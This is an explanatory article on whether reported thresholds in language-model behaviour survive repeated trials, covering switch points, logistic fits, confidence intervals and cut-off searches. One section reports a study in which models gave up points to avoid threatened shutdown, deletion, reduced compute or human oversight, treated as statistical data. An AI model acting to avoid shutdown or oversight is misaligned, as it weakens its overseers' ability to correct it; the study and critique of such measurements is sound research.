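# Testing whether a reported threshold holds up under repeated trials

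## What a threshold finding claims and what a repeat can test

A threshold finding is a report that an AI system's behaviour changes sharply once some quantity, such as the size of a penalty, the difficulty of a puzzle or the size of the system itself, passes a certain level. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, reported that some language models (programs that write text piece by piece) gave up points in a game once the threatened pain became intense enough. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported a "complete accuracy collapse" beyond a certain puzzle size. Researchers have also long debated "emergent" abilities, which seem to arrive suddenly as models grow. The usual way to test such a finding is to repeat the experiment, but a repeat can keep nearly everything the same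 or change nearly everything, and the statement "there is a threshold" contains more than one claim.

### The response curve and its three claims

In an invented case, a researcher gives a language model the job of booking train tickets and varies the fare in the prompt over ten levels, from €50 to €140. At each level the researcher collects 50 responses and counts the bookings. The response curve plots the share of responses that are bookings against the fare. The table gives the counts for the original run and four repeats.

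| Fare | Original run | Gradual, same place | Sharp, later | Gradual, later | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | 50 | 48 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| €60 | 50 | 45 | 50 | 49 | 39 |
| €70 | 49 | 40 | 49 | 48 | 40 |
| €80 | 48 | 35 | 50 | 45 | 42 |
| €90 | 45 | 28 | 49 | 42 | 38 |
| €100 | 5 | 22 | 48 | 38 | 40 |
| €110 | 3 | 15 | 45 | 33 | 43 |
| €120 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 28 | 39 |
| €130 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 22 | 37 |
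| €140 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 17 | 41 |
| Switch point | €95 | €95 | €115 | €125 | none |
| Transition width | €10 | €70 | €10 | over €60 | none |

The switch point is the level at which a fitted response curve crosses a stated probability, usually one half. Here, the curve consists of straight lines between the counts. The transition width is the range of levels over which the response goes from 90% to 10%, or the reverse. In the original run, the switch occurs somewhere between €90 and €100, the two neighbouring tested levels that form its bracket. No level between them was tested, so the estimate of €95 depends partly on the straight-line fit.

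Someone who reports that "the model stops booking at about €95" claims that the response changes with the fare, that the change happens at a particular fare (its location), and that it is abrupt (its sharpness). Location and sharpness both presuppose a change, so the flat column refutes all three claims. If the booking rate declines gradually and passes through one half at exactly €95, the location is right but the sharpness is wrong. If it drops as abruptly as claimed, but at €115, only the location is wrong. If the decline is gradual and reaches one half at a higher fare than claimed, only the claim that the response changes with the fare is correct.

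Which claim matters depends on how the result will be used. A company that wants to keep fares below the point where bookings stop needs to know where the threshold is. Someone arguing that the model applies a fixed price limit needs evidence that the change is sharp. Showing that the fare affects the model at all requires only evidence of a change, and that conclusion may still hold if a repeat "fails to find the threshold".

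### Thresholds found and thresholds set

The €95 threshold was found in data, but some thresholds, such as the pass mark of an examination, are set by decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The European Commission can amend that figure as the technology develops. A repeated experiment could refute the €95 threshold but not the legal one. Researchers might find that models just above the legal threshold behave much like models just below it, which would be an argument for moving it, but it stays where it is until the Commission acts.

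Thresholds found in data often still depend on a researcher's choice. Using one half as the level that defines the threshold is a convention. Had the researcher asked where bookings fall to 80%, the answer would be about €91 for the original run and €70 for the gradual decline with the same switch point. The choice of level matters a good deal when the curve is gradual but hardly at all when it is steep. Researchers also choose cut-offs, values that divide results into two groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) counted a trained model as successful if its accuracy on long additions rose above 20%. A reader can mistake a chosen cut-off for a threshold found in the data. When scores rise steadily, a pass mark turns them into a run of fails followed by a run of passes, which looks like a jump to a reader who sees only the verdicts.

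### Where the randomness comes from

The 50 responses at one fare differ because of how language models write. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one of them, a process that Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* calls sampling. Temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives candidate *i* the score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the candidate's probability is

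*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Two candidates with probabilities of 60% and 40% when *T* is 1 have probabilities of 69% and 31% when *T* is 0.5. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely one, but small differences between runs can remain. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of public AI-testing bodies, identifies the way a provider processes requests in batches as one cause.

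Two numbers, called seeds, control most of the remaining randomness. The sampling seed sets the random choices made while a trained model writes an answer, so changing it gives another answer from the same model. The training seed sets a model's random starting weights and the order of its training data, so a new one produces a different model.

Variation across sampling seeds does not indicate how much results will vary across training runs, or vice versa. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that, on competition mathematics, scores of fixed models had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 1.2 points over three sampling seeds, and three separate training runs differed by a similarly small 0.3 points. By contrast, Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, cite 16 identical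 training runs of one small neural network with final accuracies from 8.6% to 99.0%.

### Six kinds of repeat

Researchers don't agree on what to call different kinds of repeats. Desai and colleagues point to a review that covered 34 definitions of "reproducibility", "replication" and related terms. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) quotes one author's rule that "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them", but other authors use the two words the other way round. A more useful approach comes from metrology, the science of measurement. Under its international vocabulary, which *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) reprints, people should state which conditions they changed and which they kept the same. On that principle, repeats of a threshold experiment fall into six kinds, running roughly from the least changed to the most.

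One kind of repeat draws new samples from the same prompt and changes only the sampling seed. *Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2021) separates this from a rerun with the original random numbers, which should regenerate identical results and so adds little evidence. New samples can test whether chance explains any of the three claimed results, but only for one model, one prompt and one set of settings. If the true booking rate at €90 is 90%, then 50 new responses will nearly always contain between 41 and 49 bookings. A fall from 45 to 5 was never likely to be luck, so a successful repeat of this kind adds little to the original result. It would add much more if the researcher had collected only five responses per fare. Desai and colleagues argue that outsiders who repeat an experiment without checking its correctness add nothing material to its trustworthiness.

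**New decoding settings.** Temperature mainly affects how sharp a threshold looks, as a simple case shows. Suppose the whole reply is one token, "book" or "decline". If the odds of booking are *o* at temperature 1, they are *o* raised to the power 1/*T* at temperature *T*. Even odds stay even, so the switch point does not move, but all other odds become more extreme as the temperature falls. At temperature zero, the gradual decline through €95 in the table would become a perfect step, with 50 bookings out of 50 up to €90 and none from €100. A step at temperature zero is therefore weak evidence that the threshold is sharp, though its location may be right. If the model reasons at length before answering, the odds no longer follow this rule and the switch point can also move.

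**New wordings.** Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning mostly tests where the threshold lies. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two such wordings for models acting as judges of answers, with 20 trials on each of ten questions, and the majority verdict changed for several questions. It concludes that the test measures the pair of model and prompt, not the model alone. The same caution applies to a switch point. Keeling and colleagues expected theirs to shift with the wording and would not have taken a shift as evidence against the underlying sensitivity. That is reasonable for a claim that behavior changes, but a shift would make it harder to present the level at which it changes as a property of the model.

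Repeating the training with new seeds tests whether a threshold belongs to a way of building models or to one particular set of weights. Zhao and colleagues trained small models of various sizes from hundreds of seeds. With the same data and settings, performance jumped suddenly with size for one seed and changed almost linearly for another. At many sizes the results were bimodal, with a cluster of failures and a cluster of successes. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. So the change held up across seeds, but its location and sharpness depended on the seed. New training runs are especially important when model size is on the horizontal axis, because each size is then a separately trained model. Fifty responses from one model still come from a single training run, and treating them as 50 independent repeats of the training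 is pseudo-replication.

Repeating an experiment with **a new implementation or a new scorer** can expose an artefact, a result that comes from the way of measuring. Rewriting an experiment from its published description is a demanding test. Desai and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce 255 papers without the original code, which succeeded for 63.5% of them. Changing the scorer can take much less work, since a researcher who has kept the original responses can score them again.

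High repeatability is a poor reason to prefer one scorer to another. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two other models' answers to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions, with the answers held fixed. When GPT-4.1 reasoned before giving its verdict, 17.7% to 21.2% of prompts changed outcome on an unchanged rerun, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% when it returned only a label. The label-only instructions also differed in a few other ways. They lowered the candidate model's score by about four points on a 100-point scale, and under the plainest of them the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The reruns could not show which version was more accurate. A threshold that depends on counting ties as failures would recur reliably under the label-only scorer but might not appear under the one that reasons first.

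Repeating the trials on a new model tests how general the threshold is. Among the nine models that Keeling and colleagues tried, some switched, some only drifted and some chose the same way at every level. If the threshold also appears in an unrelated model, that is evidence that it comes from something in the task or the measurement. If it does not, a claim about the original model is unaffected. Desai and colleagues propose that when repeats conflict, those that changed more should generally take precedence. That rule needs a limit for thresholds, because a failure in a new model cannot outweigh a success in the original when the claim was only about the original.

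### When the mistake repeats too

A boundary can pass the first of these tests and fail the rest because new samples leave in place everything else that might have produced it. Metrologists have a standard way of putting this. The JCGM, the committee that maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of a measurement's error that varies unpredictably from one repeat to the next. Systematic error stays constant or varies predictably. If the true switch point is *s*, the systematic error *b* and the random error of the *i*-th repeat *e*ᵢ, then each repeat measures

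*m*ᵢ = *s* + *b* + *e*ᵢ

and the average of many repeats approaches *s* + *b*. Suppose single estimates scatter with a standard deviation of €4 and the set-up pushes every one of them €10 too high. Sixteen independent repeats cut the uncertainty of the average to €1, and the answer is still €10 too high. It has only become more convincing.

Changing a condition helps by making part of *b* visible. When every trial uses the same wording, any effect of that wording on the switch point is constant, so it can't be detected. Using twenty wordings makes the effect appear as scatter. A repeat therefore helps only if it changes the condition that caused the error, however much it changes other conditions.

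In the train-ticket example, repeated trials could keep reproducing a drop caused by a counting error. The fares go from two digits to three between €90 and €100, exactly where the original run has its drop. Suppose the program that counts bookings recognizes only confirmations that give a two-digit price or no price. From €100 upwards, it misses every booking in which the model repeats the fare, which is nearly all of them, and the model may be booking at every price. The drop will reappear with new sampling seeds, new temperatures, most new wordings, a retrained model or a model from another company, as long as the same program does the counting, so the result will look both sharp and general. Reading the responses at €100 for a few minutes would reveal the error.

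In *Openness and Reproducibility*, Baumgaertner, Devezer and colleagues (2018) use a deliberately silly example to show that results can agree without being correct. They imagine estimating the proportion of black ravens in a population by a method that ignores the birds and always answers one half. Every laboratory that uses this method gets the same answer, but there is no reason for that answer to be right. They note that a realistic version is two laboratories running the same code with the same unnoticed error.

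Teams with separate code and equipment can still reach the same false result. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) recounts the search for the Θ⁺, a supposed five-quark particle that does not exist. Four experiments reported evidence for it in 2003, at levels of significance that would ordinarily rule out chance, and six more did so over the next couple of years. Other studies, many with far more data, found no sign of it. One was a larger continuation of an original experiment, using the same reaction and beam energy. The likely causes of the false findings include bad luck, poor estimates of the background, and a habit that separate teams can easily share, which is to look at the results before deciding which events to keep and at what mass to look for the particle.

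## Estimating where the switch lies and how uncertain it is

In the train-ticket example, straight lines between neighbouring counts gave a switch point of €95. That method uses only the two levels on either side of the crossing. Researchers more often fit one smooth curve to all the levels, usually the logistic curve. If *x* is the level and *p* is the probability of the behaviour, then

*p*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁*x*)))

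Maximum likelihood estimation finds the intercept β₀ and slope β₁ that make the observed responses most probable. The probability is one half where β₀ + β₁*x* = 0, so the switch point is −β₀/β₁. The probability is 90% where the sum equals ln 9, about 2.197, and 10% where it equals −ln 9 (for a falling curve, the 90% point comes first). The transition width is the distance between those two points, 2 ln 9/|β₁|, or about 4.39/|β₁|.

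Any logistic curve with a slope other than zero has a switch point and a transition width, so getting both from the software is not evidence of a threshold. A logistic curve also always runs all the way between 0% and 100%, moves in only one direction, and is symmetrical about its midpoint. Real response curves may lack any of these properties.

### Points against pain

Keeling and colleagues fitted this curve to models' choices in a simple game. A model is told that the goal is to maximise points, then picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many. Picking 3 also brings a "momentary feeling of pain". The researchers varied the pain's intensity on two scales, one numbered from 1 to 10 and the other with eight verbal steps from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". Nine models each answered 50 times per level at temperature 1, with one wording for each scale. The researchers grouped refusals with choices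 of 1 and 2, and compared these with choices of 3. In a control version with no pain, all nine models picked 3 in all 50 runs.

The table shows five of the six models that picked 3 significantly less often on the number scale as the pain increased. The slopes are the published ones. The switch points come from refitting the curve to the published counts, which reproduces those slopes.

| Model | % picking 3 at levels 1 to 10 | Slope β₁ | Switch point | Transition width (levels) |
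|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100, 100, 30, 0, 4, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −2.79 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 96, 100, 40, 22, 2, 4, 2, 0, 0, 0 | −1.61 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Command R+ | 98, 98, 98, 100, 86, 24, 35, 10, 0, 0 | −1.46 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28, 30, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1.18 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| LLaMA 3.1-405b | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 98, 96, 88, 64, 68 | −0.86 | 10.4 | 5.1 |

Keeling and colleagues reported a "critical threshold" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ because most of the models' responses switched within the scale. These switches differed in width. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from nearly always picking 3 to nearly never picking it in under two levels, while Command R+ took three. Converting the published confidence intervals for the odds ratio, exp(β₁), gives intervals for the width of about 1.3 to 2.2 levels for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.2 to 3.5 for GPT-4o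 and 3.9 to 7.3 for LLaMA 3.1-405b.

The same phrase also covered a much more gradual case. In a second game, where picking 2 brought pleasure, Command R+ was again counted as switching after a critical threshold on the number scale. Its slope was −0.32, which gives a transition width of almost 14 levels, wider than the ten-level scale itself.

A fitted curve of the wrong shape can shift the estimated switch, as in GPT-4o's pain results. The curve gives an 86% chance of picking 3 at level 2, where the model did so in all 50 runs, and a 56% chance at level 3, where it did so in 20 of 50. The observed rate drops steeply and then tails off, which a symmetrical curve cannot match. Straight lines between the observed rates cross 50% at about level 2.8, while the fitted curve crosses at 3.2.

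A response that reverses causes more trouble. On the word scale, Command R+ picked 3 in every run at "intense", in 10% of runs at "very intense" and in none at "extremely intense". At "excruciating" it went back to picking 3 in 98% of runs. A logistic curve cannot represent a reversal, so the fit produced a slope of −0.55. That slope implies a transition width of eight steps, which is more than the whole scale, even though the model's main switch took a single step. Keeling and colleagues suspect that the model did not treat "excruciating" as worse than "extremely intense". Claude 3 Opus's results fit that explanation, since it refused to play in 76% of runs at "extremely intense" and only 8% at "excruciating". If the order of the levels is in doubt, the switch point and the width have no clear meaning.

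### Three ways to put an interval on a switch point

The slope and the intercept are both estimates, and the switch point is their ratio, so its uncertainty depends on both. The *delta method* approximates it from their variances, *V*₀₀ for the intercept and *V*₁₁ for the slope, and their covariance *V*₀₁. If *s* is the estimated switch point, then

Var(*s*) ≈ (*V*₀₀ + 2*sV*₀₁ + *s*²*V*₁₁) / β₁²

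The 95% interval is *s* plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this. For the refitted curves, it runs from 2.7 to 3.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2.9 to 3.4 for GPT-4o and from 9.7 to 11.0 for LLaMA 3.1-405b. LLaMA's interval is the widest partly because its curve is the shallowest, and partly because its switch point lies beyond the data, where a small error in the slope shifts the estimate a lot.

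The delta method always gives a symmetrical interval. *Fieller's method* does not. It tests each candidate level *s*₀ and keeps those that satisfy

(β₀ + β₁*s*₀)² ≤ 1.96² (*V*₀₀ + 2*s*₀*V*₀₁ + *s*₀²*V*₁₁)

The accepted levels are those at which a probability of one half is compatible with the data. For LLaMA 3.1-405b they run from 9.9 to 11.2, extending further above the estimate than below it. If the slope does not differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, the set of accepted levels has no limit in at least one direction. This makes sense because a response that may not change at all may not have a switch point.

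LLaMA 3.1-8b, the sixth model with a significant slope, comes close to this. It picked 3 in about 10% of runs across the whole scale, with a slope of −0.11 and a *p*-value of 0.046. The fitted curve crosses one half at roughly −15, an impossible pain level, and the Fieller interval extends hundreds of levels below zero. The delta method would give a much shorter and more misleading interval.

The third method is the *bootstrap*. A program draws new data sets at random from the observed responses, with replacement, refits the curve to each one and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the switch points. It needs no formula and works for any curve, but the researcher has to decide what to draw, and drawing single responses captures only how much answers to the same prompt vary. None of the three methods corrects for responses that depend on one another or for a curve of the wrong shape.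 A wrong curve shape is why GPT-4o's straight-line estimate of 2.8 lies just outside its delta interval.

All three intervals depend heavily on a few levels. A level contributes information in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 50% and almost zero when *p* is near 0% or 100%. In the fit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 50 responses at level 3 supply about two thirds of the information about where the switch lies, while the 250 responses from level 6 upwards supply almost none. A repeat of the experiment could locate the switch more precisely by moving those 250 runs to levels between 2 and 4.

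### Brackets and the edge of the tested range

Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked 3 in all 50 runs at level 2 and in 15 of 50 at level 3. If the rate of picking 3 never rises as the level increases, the switch lies between those two levels, but the fitted value of 2.9 depends on the assumed curve. A rate that stayed at 100% until 2.1, or until 2.95, and then fell could have produced the same counts. Runs at 2.5 would narrow the range, while more runs at levels 2 and 3 would only measure the rates at those levels more precisely.

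The bracket is itself an estimate. For GPT-4o, the counts also place the switch between levels 2 and 3, but the 20 choices out of 50 at level 3 are compatible with a true rate between about 28% and 54%, so the switch could lie slightly above 3.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, based their threshold claims on counts and brackets, and used fitted curves only as a supplement. They gave 12 models engineering problems in which a steel beam carries a load, or a disk spins at a speed, a known percentage above or below the physical limit. A problem above the limit has no valid answer, so the model should reject it. The upper end of their bracket is the smallest tested excess at which the model rejects at least half the impossible problems and also does so at every larger excess. The lower end is the next smaller excess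 tested. They call the bracket "descriptive, not a confidence interval".

On one dense set of beams, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rejected none of six impossible loads at 0.03% above the limit and all six at 0.1%, so the switch lies somewhere between those values. When Yang and Wang fitted a curve to these results, every position for the step within that range fitted equally well. A midpoint would depend on the choice of scale, since it is 0.065% on an ordinary scale and 0.055% on a logarithmic one. The range also doesn't describe the model in general, because above it Fable 5.1 missed 1 of 24 impossible beams in the dense set but 5 of 20 in the main one.

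Some brackets are supported by more evidence than others. The upper end of Fable 5.1's bracket is reasonably secure, because six rejections out of six are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 61% to 100%. Haiku 5.5's bracket on the main set of beams, 1% to 3%, depends on two rejections out of four at each excess from 3% upwards. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 85%, and one different answer could have moved the bracket.

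Three other models, Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra, each rejected at least 69 of 70 impossible problems, including those at 0.01%, the smallest excess tested. Yang and Wang therefore reported only that these models' thresholds lie at or below 0.01%. A lower estimate from a fitted curve would have been extrapolation.

Two of the switch points in the pain table have this problem. LLaMA 3.1-405b still picked 3 in 68% of runs at level 10, which the prompt defined as the worst pain imaginable, so a switch at 10.4 has no meaning in the game. GPT-4o mini picked 3 in only 28% of runs at level 1. Its fitted curve puts the switch at 0.5 and implies that it would pick 3 about two thirds of the time at level 0, but it picked 3 every time in the control, which did not mention pain. The curve may be wrong below level 1, or mentioning pain at all may change the response. Trials at level 0 that keep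 the pain sentence would distinguish these explanations.

### When the data give no finite slope

A logistic fit has no single best estimate when the switch is perfectly sharp. Suppose a model picks 3 in all 50 runs at each level from 0 to 4 and never from 5 to 10. This is called complete separation, because every response below some level is of one kind and every response above it is of the other. With the switch point held at 4.5, a slope of −5 gives a log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the observed responses) of about −7.9, a slope of −10 gives −0.7, and a slope of −20 gives −0.005. The log-likelihood keeps rising as the curve gets steeper but never reaches its maximum of zero, so no finite slope is best. The data don't determine the switch point either, since a steep enough curve centered anywhere between 4 and 5 brings the log-likelihood arbitrarily close to zero.

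Software then either stops at an arbitrary steep slope or returns an error. The usual significance test, the Wald test, becomes useless because it divides the slope by its standard error, which grows faster than the slope. The *p*-value therefore approaches 1 even though the data show the clearest possible change.

The slope also has no finite estimate if mixed responses occur at only one level, which statisticians call quasi-complete separation. Keeling and colleagues gave no slope for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the word scale and described the data as perfectly separated. In fact, the model picked 3 in every run up to "mild", in 9 of 50 at "moderate" and never after that. Its results on the number scale look almost the same, except for three stray choices of 3, two at level 5 and one at level 6. Without them, that slope would have no finite estimate either, so the width of 1.6 levels depends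 on three responses out of 500.

A bootstrap shows this fragility. If it resamples responses separately at each level, about 5% of the new data sets will contain none of the three strays, and their fitted widths will be effectively zero. The 95% interval for the width would then start at zero, whereas the interval calculated from the odds ratio started at 1.3.

A response that never changes also leaves the slope undefined. On the number scale, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 never picked 3 at any level of pain. The published table gives all three the same slope, 1.27, with a *p*-value of 0.999 and an interval for the odds ratio that runs from zero to infinity. That slope is only the value at which the fitting software stopped, so comparing it with the other slopes is meaningless.

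Separated data still limit how wide the transition can be. Fifty choices out of 50 at one level imply a true rate above about 93%, and none out of 50 at the next implies one below about 7%. The whole transition therefore fits within one step, and a researcher can report that bound on its width with the bracket. Another option is a penalised fit, which discourages extreme slopes and so always returns a finite one, but that slope depends partly on the penalty.

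Stray responses far from the switch need a different remedy. Yang and Wang followed perception research in adding two parameters to their curve, one for a floor of false alarms and one for occasional lapses at the other end, so the curve no longer has to flatten to fit a few odd answers. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though, a lapse parameter could account for all three stray responses and again leave the slope without a finite estimate. Those data put an upper limit on the width but no reliable lower limit.

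### Testing a classification of switches

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, extended the game by replacing pain with outcomes that might matter to an AI system. In five versions, the threatened penalty for picking 3 was less computing power, restricted capabilities, a shutdown, human oversight or deletion. In the sixth, picking 2 earned the model free time. They ranked intensity from 0 (none) to 10 and collected 50 responses at each rank from eight models, which gave 48 combinations of model and version.

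The slope was significant in 23 pairs. Mikaelson and colleagues report that 15 of these had a switch point within the scale's range of 0 to 10, though their regression table contains 16. The other significant pairs had switch points extrapolated beyond the scale, such as 16.4 for GPT-5 and less computing power and −5.6 for GPT-4o and shutdown.

They then sorted the pairs by *p*-value, effect size and the pattern of the transition. They classed one pair as an adaptive trade-off, four as threshold-based, 17 as weak and 26 as no trade-off. Separately, they labelled the transitions of 22 pairs (45.8%) "unstable" and took this as a sign that current AI systems lack unified preference structures. All three criteria have faults that affect the result.

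Mikaelson and colleagues assigned *p* = 0 when the software reported perfect separation. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched completely between ranks 4 and 5 for deletion, and the *p*-value was effectively zero. In a smaller rerun, with ten responses per rank and a sentence saying that this was the final round, it switched just as completely between ranks 3 and 4, but the published *p*-value is 0.998. Neither *p*-value measures the strength of the evidence, although zero is much closer to the truth in this case.

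The same convention can make a trivial difference look certain. The published figures imply that in the final-round data for GPT-4o and free time, only one response out of 110 differed from the rest, at rank 0. This difference received *p* = 0, even though a single odd response would fall at rank 0 by chance one time in 11.

**The effect size.** The measure is Cohen's *d*, a difference between two means divided by a pooled standard deviation. Mikaelson and colleagues compared the mean share at ranks 0 to 5 with the mean share at ranks 6 to 10. Suppose the share is the same at every rank except one low rank, where it is higher by *h*. The two means then differ by *h*/6. The sample variance of the six low ranks is *h*²/6 and that of the five high ranks is zero, so the pooled standard deviation is √(*h*²/12), and

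*d* = (*h*/6) / (*h*/√12) = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577

The height *h* cancels out, so a single low rank that differs from the others by two percentage points gets the same effect size as one that differs by 100. The published tables confirm this, with *d* at 0.5774 for pairs whose shares range over 100, 60, 50, 48 and 10 points. For a single high rank, the same calculation gives 0.632, which is the figure for GPT-5 and oversight, where the share varied by two points, or one response in 50. By the conventions that Mikaelson and colleagues cite, 0.632 is a medium effect.

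The measure also depends on where a switch falls. If a model switches completely after the first *k* ranks, with *k* no greater than 6, then *d* = √(5*k* / (3(6 − *k*))). A switch between ranks 0 and 1 gives *d* = 0.58, and one between ranks 4 and 5 gives 2.89, the published values for deletion in Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A switch between ranks 5 and 6 would make *d* infinite. Both Claude models went from always picking 3 to never picking it, so the fivefold difference in "effect size" reflects only how far each switch was from the dividing line. Because Claude Opus 4.1 switched as soon as there was any chance of deletion, its data give no evidence that the size of the chance mattered.

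A transition counted as gradual or as a binary switch only if the shares moved in one direction across all 11 ranks. With 50 responses per rank, chance alone produces reversals. If the true rate is 96% at two neighbouring ranks, the observed shares come out in the wrong order about 40% of the time. Over five such ranks, at least one reversal appears about 95% of the time. A model with a perfectly stable switch and a little scatter on either side will therefore usually fail the test. None of the six significant curves that Keeling and colleagues found for pain on the number scale would pass, including the steep one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rises from 0% to 4% after its drop.

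This rule largely decided the outcome. All 17 "weak" pairs had significant slopes and effect sizes above 0.5 but missed a higher class because their transitions were "unstable". One, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with restricted capabilities, had shares that spanned 100 points and an effect size of 3.56.

Some of the labels may still be right. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and less computing power, the published slope, switch point and effect size all match a model that always picked 3 at ranks 0 and 2 and never at rank 1 or above rank 2. Chance is very unlikely to produce that reversal. A better rule would separate such cases from noise. It could average neighbouring levels that are in the wrong order until the curve moves in one direction, then check whether the counts differ from that curve by more than chance would explain. Until someone runs such a test on the raw counts, the 45.8% figure is not good evidence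 that the models' preferences are unstable.

### A switch point that claims no break

Some researchers use a switch point only to summarise a gradual curve. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, publishes a 50% time horizon for each model. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR does not claim that a model's abilities break down at that length.

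METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the roughly 230 tasks range from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30, and that the confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. The intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks, then attempts. They therefore account for chance in which tasks were included, which matters a lot when few tasks are long.

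Adding test levels near the switch can narrow the uncertainty interval around its estimated location. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded its task collection from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The upper bound of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 long tasks, so the levels, which here are task lengths, are uncertain as well as the success rates.

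By the February 2026 estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of success on tasks 14 hours 30 minutes long and an 80% chance on tasks 1 hour 3 minutes long. On a logistic curve, those two figures imply a 90% chance at about 14 minutes and a 10% chance at more than 900 hours. Task length increases by a factor of about 4,000 between the 90% and 10% points, and most of the range between the 50% and 10% points lies beyond the longest task METR had.

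## Choosing the cut-off after seeing the data

Because Mikaelson and colleagues used a fixed cut-off, their effect sizes depended on where each switch fell. An obvious fix is to try every possible cut-off and keep the one that best separates the results. Medical researchers have long done this to find the blood value or tumour measurement that best divides patients into high and low risk. Statisticians call the result a maximally selected statistic and have studied its problems in some detail.

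### What the search does to the result

In the "No change" column of the train-ticket table, the model books about 80% of the time whatever the fare. Ten fares allow nine possible cut-offs. For each one, the researcher compares the booking rates above and below it and calculates a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the fare had no effect. A single comparison chosen in advance would give a *p*-value below 0.05 in 5% of such experiments. With nine comparisons, the smallest *p*-value falls below 0.05 in roughly a quarter of experiments. The rate would be 37% if the comparisons were independent, but neighbouring cut-offs divide most of the responses in the same way, so their results tend to agree.

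The search also exaggerates the difference between the two sides. With 500 responses and a true rate of 80% at every fare, a difference between the lower five fares and the upper five is significant only if it reaches about 7 percentage points. If the cut-off separates one fare from the other nine, the difference has to reach about 12 points. Every false threshold therefore shows a jump of at least about 7 points, when the true jump is zero. The search exaggerates real differences too, because the researcher keeps the cut-off where chance has added most to the gap. Chance variation differs between experiments, so the chosen cut-off also changes from one to the next.

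Testing more cut-offs raises the false-positive rate, and a larger sample does not lower it. Polley and Dignam (2021), in *Statistical Considerations in the Evaluation of Continuous Biomarkers*, simulated survival times that were unrelated to a marker and searched the middle 80% of the marker's values for the best cut-off. They generated 5,000 data sets for each combination of sample size and number of cut-offs. With 300 patients, the false-positive rate was 37.3% for 50 cut-offs and 43.3% for 300 cut-offs. The rate hardly changed between 100 and 500 patients, because each test already accounts for the sample size.

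### Correcting the *p*-value

Miller and Siegmund worked out in 1982 how the best of many such tests behaves when there is no real effect. Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher, in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, give the resulting correction. Let *p*min be the smallest *p*-value found, and let *z* be the size that a standard normal variable exceeds, in either direction, with that probability. If φ(*z*) is the height of the normal curve at *z*, and the search leaves out a share ε of the data at each end, then

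*p*cor ≈ φ(*z*)(*z* − 1/*z*) ln((1 − ε)²/ε²) + 4φ(*z*)/*z*

For a best *p*-value of 0.05 and a search over the middle 80% of the data, *z* is 1.96, φ(*z*) is 0.058, ε is 0.1 and the logarithm is ln 81, or 4.39. The two terms are 0.37 and 0.12, so the corrected *p*-value is 0.49. A researcher who searches this widely can expect to find a "significant" cut-off about half the time even when the variable is unrelated to the outcome.

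Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994), in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*, supplied a shorter form for the middle 80%, which needs only a pocket calculator:

*p*cor ≈ −1.63 *p*min (1 + 2.35 ln *p*min)

The table compares the two formulas and adds a search over the middle 90%.

| Best *p*-value found | Miller–Siegmund, middle 80% | Altman, middle 80% | Miller–Siegmund, middle 90% |
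|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.093 | 0.12 |
| 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.044 | 0.059 |
| 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.033 |

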